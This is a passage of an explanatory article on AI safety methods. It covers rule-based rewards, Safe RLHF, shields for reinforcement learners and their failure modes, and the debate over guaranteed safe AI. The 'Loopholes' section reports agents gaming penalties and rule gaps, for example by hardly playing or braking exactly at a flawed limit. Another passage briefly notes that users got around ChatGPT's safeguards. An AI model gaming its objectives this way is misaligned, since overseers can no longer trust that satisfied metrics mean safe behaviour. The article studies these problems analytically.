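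Written rules are easier to inspect and change than thousands of labels. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some labellers favoured replies that gave people considering self-harm a US hotline number, which is useless in other countries. A developer can correct this kind of mistake directly by editing the rules.

Mu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, which combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for the one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for the one trained only to be helpful. The improvement over the helpful-only model was small. The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its size, with the largest judging 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 44%.

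Both methods work with real language models, so they avoid the gap between a simulated body and a physical one. But the prompts only approximate what users might ask. Both methods also mainly judge one reply at a time, so they could miss a dangerous request that a user splits into several harmless-looking questions. A temporal-logic rule could in principle cover a whole conversation, but the propositions in rule-based rewards describe only single replies.

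### Safe RLHF since 2025

Later research on Safe RLHF has focused on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint.

*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats a person's use of a model as a series of interactions with no fixed end. Its two algorithms use multipliers and learn from human preferences without first fitting a reward model. The paper proves that they converge to the best policy within the cost limits, and that the number of preference queries they need grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. Because the method discounts later interactions, harm late in a long series counts for less.

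*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the safety requirement to training itself. Some RLHF algorithms make small random changes to a model and ask people to judge the results, so they run many trial versions that nobody intends to release. The paper's algorithm keeps the main model and all of these versions within the harmlessness limits with high probability. This matters when real users give the feedback. Limits on expected cost would still allow an occasional harmful reply.

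## When the rules, sensors or models are wrong

A shield guarantees that the agent's behavior satisfies a formula, assuming a particular model of the environment. If the formula or the model is wrong, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe in its actual environment.

Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, and its shield applies the brakes once an obstacle is within 20 metres. In the model, braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so it stops in 14 metres. On ice, braking slows it by only 1 metre per second every second, and it needs 98 metres. Because the rules don't account for grip, the shield still starts braking only at 20 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 45 kilometres per hour.

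### Causes that nobody listed

The formula G ¬collision is correct on both dry and icy roads, but the model is wrong because it leaves out grip. In a probabilistic logic shield, the rules are the model, and the driving program described earlier gives braking a safety of 1 in all weather. The action-rejecting shield in Car Racing probably failed for a similar reason.

A penalty for collisions needs no such model. If training includes icy roads and the agent can observe something that goes with ice, such as the temperature, it can learn to slow down in cold weather because it loses points whenever it slides into something. It can learn this even though no designer thought of grip. An agent trained only in summer will approach the obstacle on an icy road as fast as the shielded car does.

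Overlooking an unsafe event is worse than overlooking one of its causes. If the designer never thinks of cutting off a cyclist as unsafe, formal logic and reward penalties fail in the same way, because no formula forbids it and no penalty applies to it. If the rules are written down, someone else at least has a chance to notice the omission.

### When "obstacle" does not mean obstacle

The formula refers to an "obstacle", but the car's camera supplies only pixels. A labelling program, usually a neural network, detects whether an obstacle is present. If it misses a pale lorry against a bright sky, the shield receives "no obstacle" and allows the car to accelerate.

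Checking several frames helps less when the network's errors are not independent. If they were independent, a network that missed obstacles in one frame in a hundred would miss three in a row only once in a million times. But the lorry looks much the same in the next frame, so the network may miss it in all three. Using probabilities instead of yes-or-no outputs helps only if the probabilities are accurate. If the network gives the lorry a 1% chance of being there, the shield has no basis for restricting the agent. The noisy-sensor experiments with probabilistic logic shields hardly tested this, because their networks were over 99% accurate.

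A penalty needs a collision detector only during training, and in a simulator that detector can be perfect. The trained policy still has to recognise the lorry from the same pixels, so it too may hit the lorry. If training takes place on real roads, detector errors distort the penalty. A detector that misses a tenth of scrapes at random reduces the average penalty by a tenth, which a slightly larger K corrects. If it misses every scrape with a bicycle, those scrapes go unpenalised whatever the value of K.

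### Shields for a range of possible probabilities

A probabilistic shield also needs outcome probabilities, which designers often estimate from samples. If a hundred trips on the short route happen to include no crash, the estimated risk is zero, and a shield built on that estimate lets the vehicle take the short route every time.

The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. A shield allows only policies that meet the safety requirement under the worst probabilities in those intervals. Under some assumptions, they prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the intervals, and that for every policy that is safe in this sense, the shield allows either that policy or one that gets nearly as much reward.

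Suppose the limit on crashes is 0.5% per trip, and the designer knows that the long route has no crash risk. The table shows what their formula for a 95% interval gives for the short route.

| Trips sampled | Crashes seen | Interval for the crash risk | Largest share of short trips allowed | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 14% | 8.28 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.48% to 1.83% | 27% | 8.55 |
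| 20,000 | 200 | 0.87% to 1.15% | 44% | 8.87 |
| Risk known exactly | | 1% | 50% | 9 |

Uncertainty about the probabilities lowers the vehicle's reward instead of causing crashes. When many probabilities are unknown, their intervals must be wider so that all of them hold at once, but the effect is moderate. For a grid with 225 cells and five actions, the upper bound on the probability of an event that never occurred in the samples is about 4.4 times as high as it would be with a single unknown probability.

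If the designer doesn't know that the long route is safe, its crash risk could still be as high as 3.6% after a hundred crash-free trips. No policy is then certain to meet the limit, and no shield can be built. More crash-free trips narrow the range of possible risks but never show that a crash is impossible. To rule one out, the designer has to assume a minimum probability for any event that can happen. If that minimum is 0.5%, about 740 crash-free trips are enough, but if it is one in a billion, the designer needs about 3.7 billion.

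Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks, including versions of Pacman and a grid with bombs. They set the overall confidence at 95% and used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, shields built on simple estimates often failed to meet the safety requirement, although their agents earned good rewards. The robust shields met the requirement in every case where the researchers could build them. On slippery Pacman, the smallest samples gave confidence intervals too wide to build any shield.

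These tests were fairly lenient. Four of the six tasks required only a 50% chance of obeying the rule, and the researchers evaluated each policy on 45 episodes, 15 in each of three training runs. A policy that broke its rule in 6% of episodes would have about a 6% chance of completing all 45 without a violation. For the strictest task, which required 99%, the proof is therefore much better evidence than the experiment.

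The proof assumes three things. The labels must be correct. The designer must have a simulator, or records, covering every action in every state that matters for safety. At 20,000 samples per action in each state, even the 225-cell grid needs 22.5 million. Finally, the samples must come from the environment in which the agent will operate, because the method protects against having too little data but not against data from different conditions. For example, 20,000 braking tests on dry roads give a very narrow interval, but the true value on ice lies far outside it.

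### Rules that leave no allowed action

Two sensible rules can become impossible to obey together. A standard example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but can ignite methane:

G(high water → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

If the water is high while methane is present, the first rule requires the pump to be on at the next step and the second requires it to be off. The designer can avoid the conflict by assuming high water and methane never occur together. The specification then has the form "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". When an assumption fails, that statement is true whatever the pump does, so the specification no longer constrains the pump.

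An agent trained with penalties never gets stuck like this. If the penalty is 50 points for each step of flooding and 1,000 for each step of running the pump while methane is present, the agent leaves the pump off. The relative sizes of the penalties settle every conflict between dangers in advance, including conflicts the designer never considered.

### Repairing a specification while the agent runs

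*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that changes its rules when an assumption fails. GR(1) is a restricted form of temporal logic for specifications made up of assumptions and guarantees, and software can build shields from it quickly.

1. A monitor detects that the environment has broken an assumption, and the agent pauses.
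2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption so that it permits what has just happened.
3. A second program checks whether any controller can still meet the guarantees.
4. If none can, this program works out how the environment would defeat every controller, and the learning program uses the result to weaken the guarantees.
5. The software builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

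For the mine, the repair changes the first rule to "pump if the water is high and there is no methane". Logic can establish only that one of the rules must be weakened. The researchers chose this one because they judged pumping in methane to be the greater danger, and a designer who uses penalties expresses the same judgement by setting the sizes of the penalties.

The agents trained in a simulated mine where the assumption held and were then tested where it sometimes failed. The rewards are negative because they consist of penalties for pumping, switching the pump and high water.

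| Controller | Reward in the test | Test episodes obeying the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed program, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO with multiplier | −691 | 1% |

CPO and PPO with a multiplier had followed the rules in every training episode. Both failed in the test because their training had not prepared them for high water and methane together, which is much the same reason the fixed shield failed.

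The 100% for the adaptive shield refers to the weakened rules, which allow the mine to flood for as long as the methane lasts. The researchers could also guarantee that high water always clears eventually, but only by adding the assumption that methane repeatedly disappears for at least two steps in a row. This is a liveness property, so no monitor can detect a violation of it.

In the second test, on Seaquest, the submarine must not run out of oxygen and should reach divers at four depths. In the model, the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test the rate doubled once the supply fell to 48 units. The fixed shield, built for the slower rate, failed in every episode. The adaptive shield prevented every oxygen failure and scored 59 points, compared with 76 for a shield that had the correct rates from the start.

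The repair can be checked by hand. The specification treats the faster rate of consumption as permanent once it begins, and at that rate a full tank of 64 units lasts 32 steps. Round trips to the four depths take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps, so the two deepest are out of reach, and the program dropped exactly those two rescue goals.

However, the designers had already included a symbol for "faster rate" in the specification, with an assumption that it never switches on, so the program only had to delete that assumption. It could not repair a specification for the car that had no symbol for grip or braking distance. The system must also survive the first violation. The submarine still had 48 units of oxygen when the rate changed, but a car might not detect the ice until it slides into a lorry.

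### Loopholes in penalties and in rules

An agent exploits a penalty when it avoids losing points in a way the designer did not want. In Seaquest, for example, Georgescu and colleagues trained CPO and PPO with a multiplier under a cost limit of 0.01. The multiplier started at 10, so running out of oxygen was heavily penalized from the start. Neither agent ran out of oxygen in the final results, but both averaged about 20 points in training, compared with 224 to 377 for the shielded agents, and the researchers describe both policies as highly conservative. The cost covers only running out of oxygen, so an agent can avoid it by hardly playing or by losing the submarine to an enemy early.

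A penalty that is too small invites the opposite behaviour, as in the docking experiments, where many agents went on relying on the override.

Logical rules can also leave some situations unconstrained, so that the agent's behavior there depends on its reward. The fixed shield in the mine enforced both rules where it could, and let the agent choose when no action obeyed both. In the test, that agent obeyed the pumping rule and broke the methane rule in every episode. High water reduced its reward and methane did not, so it ran the pump. It had never met this situation in training, so it had not discovered the loophole by trial and error.

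A learning agent can find other gaps through practice, and a small error in a rule matters most where the reward encourages the agent to go right up to the rule's limit. Suppose the road is wet and the car needs 22 metres to stop, but the rule still lets it wait until it is 20 metres from an obstacle before braking. A driver who chose braking points at random would often brake early enough, but an agent rewarded for speed learns to brake at exactly 20 metres and hits the obstacle at about 15 kilometres per hour every time.

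*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The paper requires a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by optimising further. Unlike an unlimited reward, a formula such as G ¬collision meets this requirement. But a shielded agent still maximises its reward within the rules, so it still has an incentive to exploit any gap in them.

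### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to extend this kind of guarantee to advanced AI. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has the same three components as a shield for a small grid. A world model predicts the effects of the system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

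They argue mainly that testing can find failures but cannot rule them out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better structural theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

They rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every situation. The methods in the earlier sections fit into these levels roughly as follows.

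| Level | Form of the specification | Closest method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judgements by a group of people | Safe RLHF |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | Rule-based rewards |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for limited properties | Classical shields |
| 4 | Logic whose terms neural networks connect to the world | Probabilistic logic shields |

Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable. They argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to be a serious danger, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

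Small chances of model error can add up quickly over many steps. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%.

### The critics' case

Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander to show that the program was free of certain internal faults. This did not prove that the lander would land. Software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, according to one analysis Dickson cites.

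Dickson's second objection is that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulator would need detailed measurements of a particular body to start from.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be true without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that might happen, even if it also allows for some things that can't. For example, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it through the surface of a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

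In the icy road example, a designer who doesn't know the grip can assume only that braking slows the car by at least 1 metre per second every second. The guarantee then holds on ice, but a car with 20 metres of clear road in view must never exceed 23 kilometres per hour, even in summer. The designer also has to be sure that grip never falls below what this assumption requires, for instance on spilled oil. Some critics who responded to Ammann doubted that such a model could be both true and precise enough to be useful.

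A monitor could relax the speed limit by measuring grip as the car drives. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their own driving example, with a backup system that takes over when an assumption fails. The guarantee depends on the model's assumptions, and the monitor checks them, so monitoring is still useful despite one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make it pointless.

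Specifying harm is a harder problem. A programmer can prove that two motors never run in opposite directions, but a commenter on Dickson's post asked how anyone could prove that a program never triggers an unknown fault in a database server elsewhere on the internet. The specification would have to cover every system that the program might affect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the three components only move the problem, since someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

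Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds took its example of a provably safe DNA synthesiser to mean a machine that proves any sequence harmless, and said this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied that the machine would only have to refuse sequences that are not on a list approved by a biosafety board. That rule is easy to state because people have already judged the harm, but it doesn't help judge sequences the board has not considered.

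### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Both sides accept that formal proofs work well for software and other closed systems. Ammann agrees that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for areas such as power grids and supply chains. Critics complain that supporters cite closed systems when arguing that the approach is feasible, but general AI when arguing that it is necessary.

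The supporters expected AI to greatly reduce the effort required. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro cited predictions that AI systems would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026, which they now do. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but saw modelling and specification as the greater obstacles.

Recent evidence supports that distinction. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested formal models written by language models. Of 135 game models, 134 passed an automatic validity check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The language models tended to invent features for games and to leave out expected ones in open-ended situations. The benchmark is small, and some mismatches may be equivalent models written differently. But a proof would be as worthless as the car's proof on ice if its model included an invented rule or left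 out a person. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, adds that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, planning and later updates.

The largest test of the idea named in this debate, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. It launched in 2024 under Dalrymple. Ammann is now its director and sets out its aims in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. In late 2025 ARIA shifted effort from the planned machine-learning strand to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) said that AI was changing society sooner than expected and that results come faster in information technology. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software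 and hardware correct. Success would strengthen the case for verified infrastructure, but it would not show whether anyone can write a usable specification of harm for a system that acts among people.
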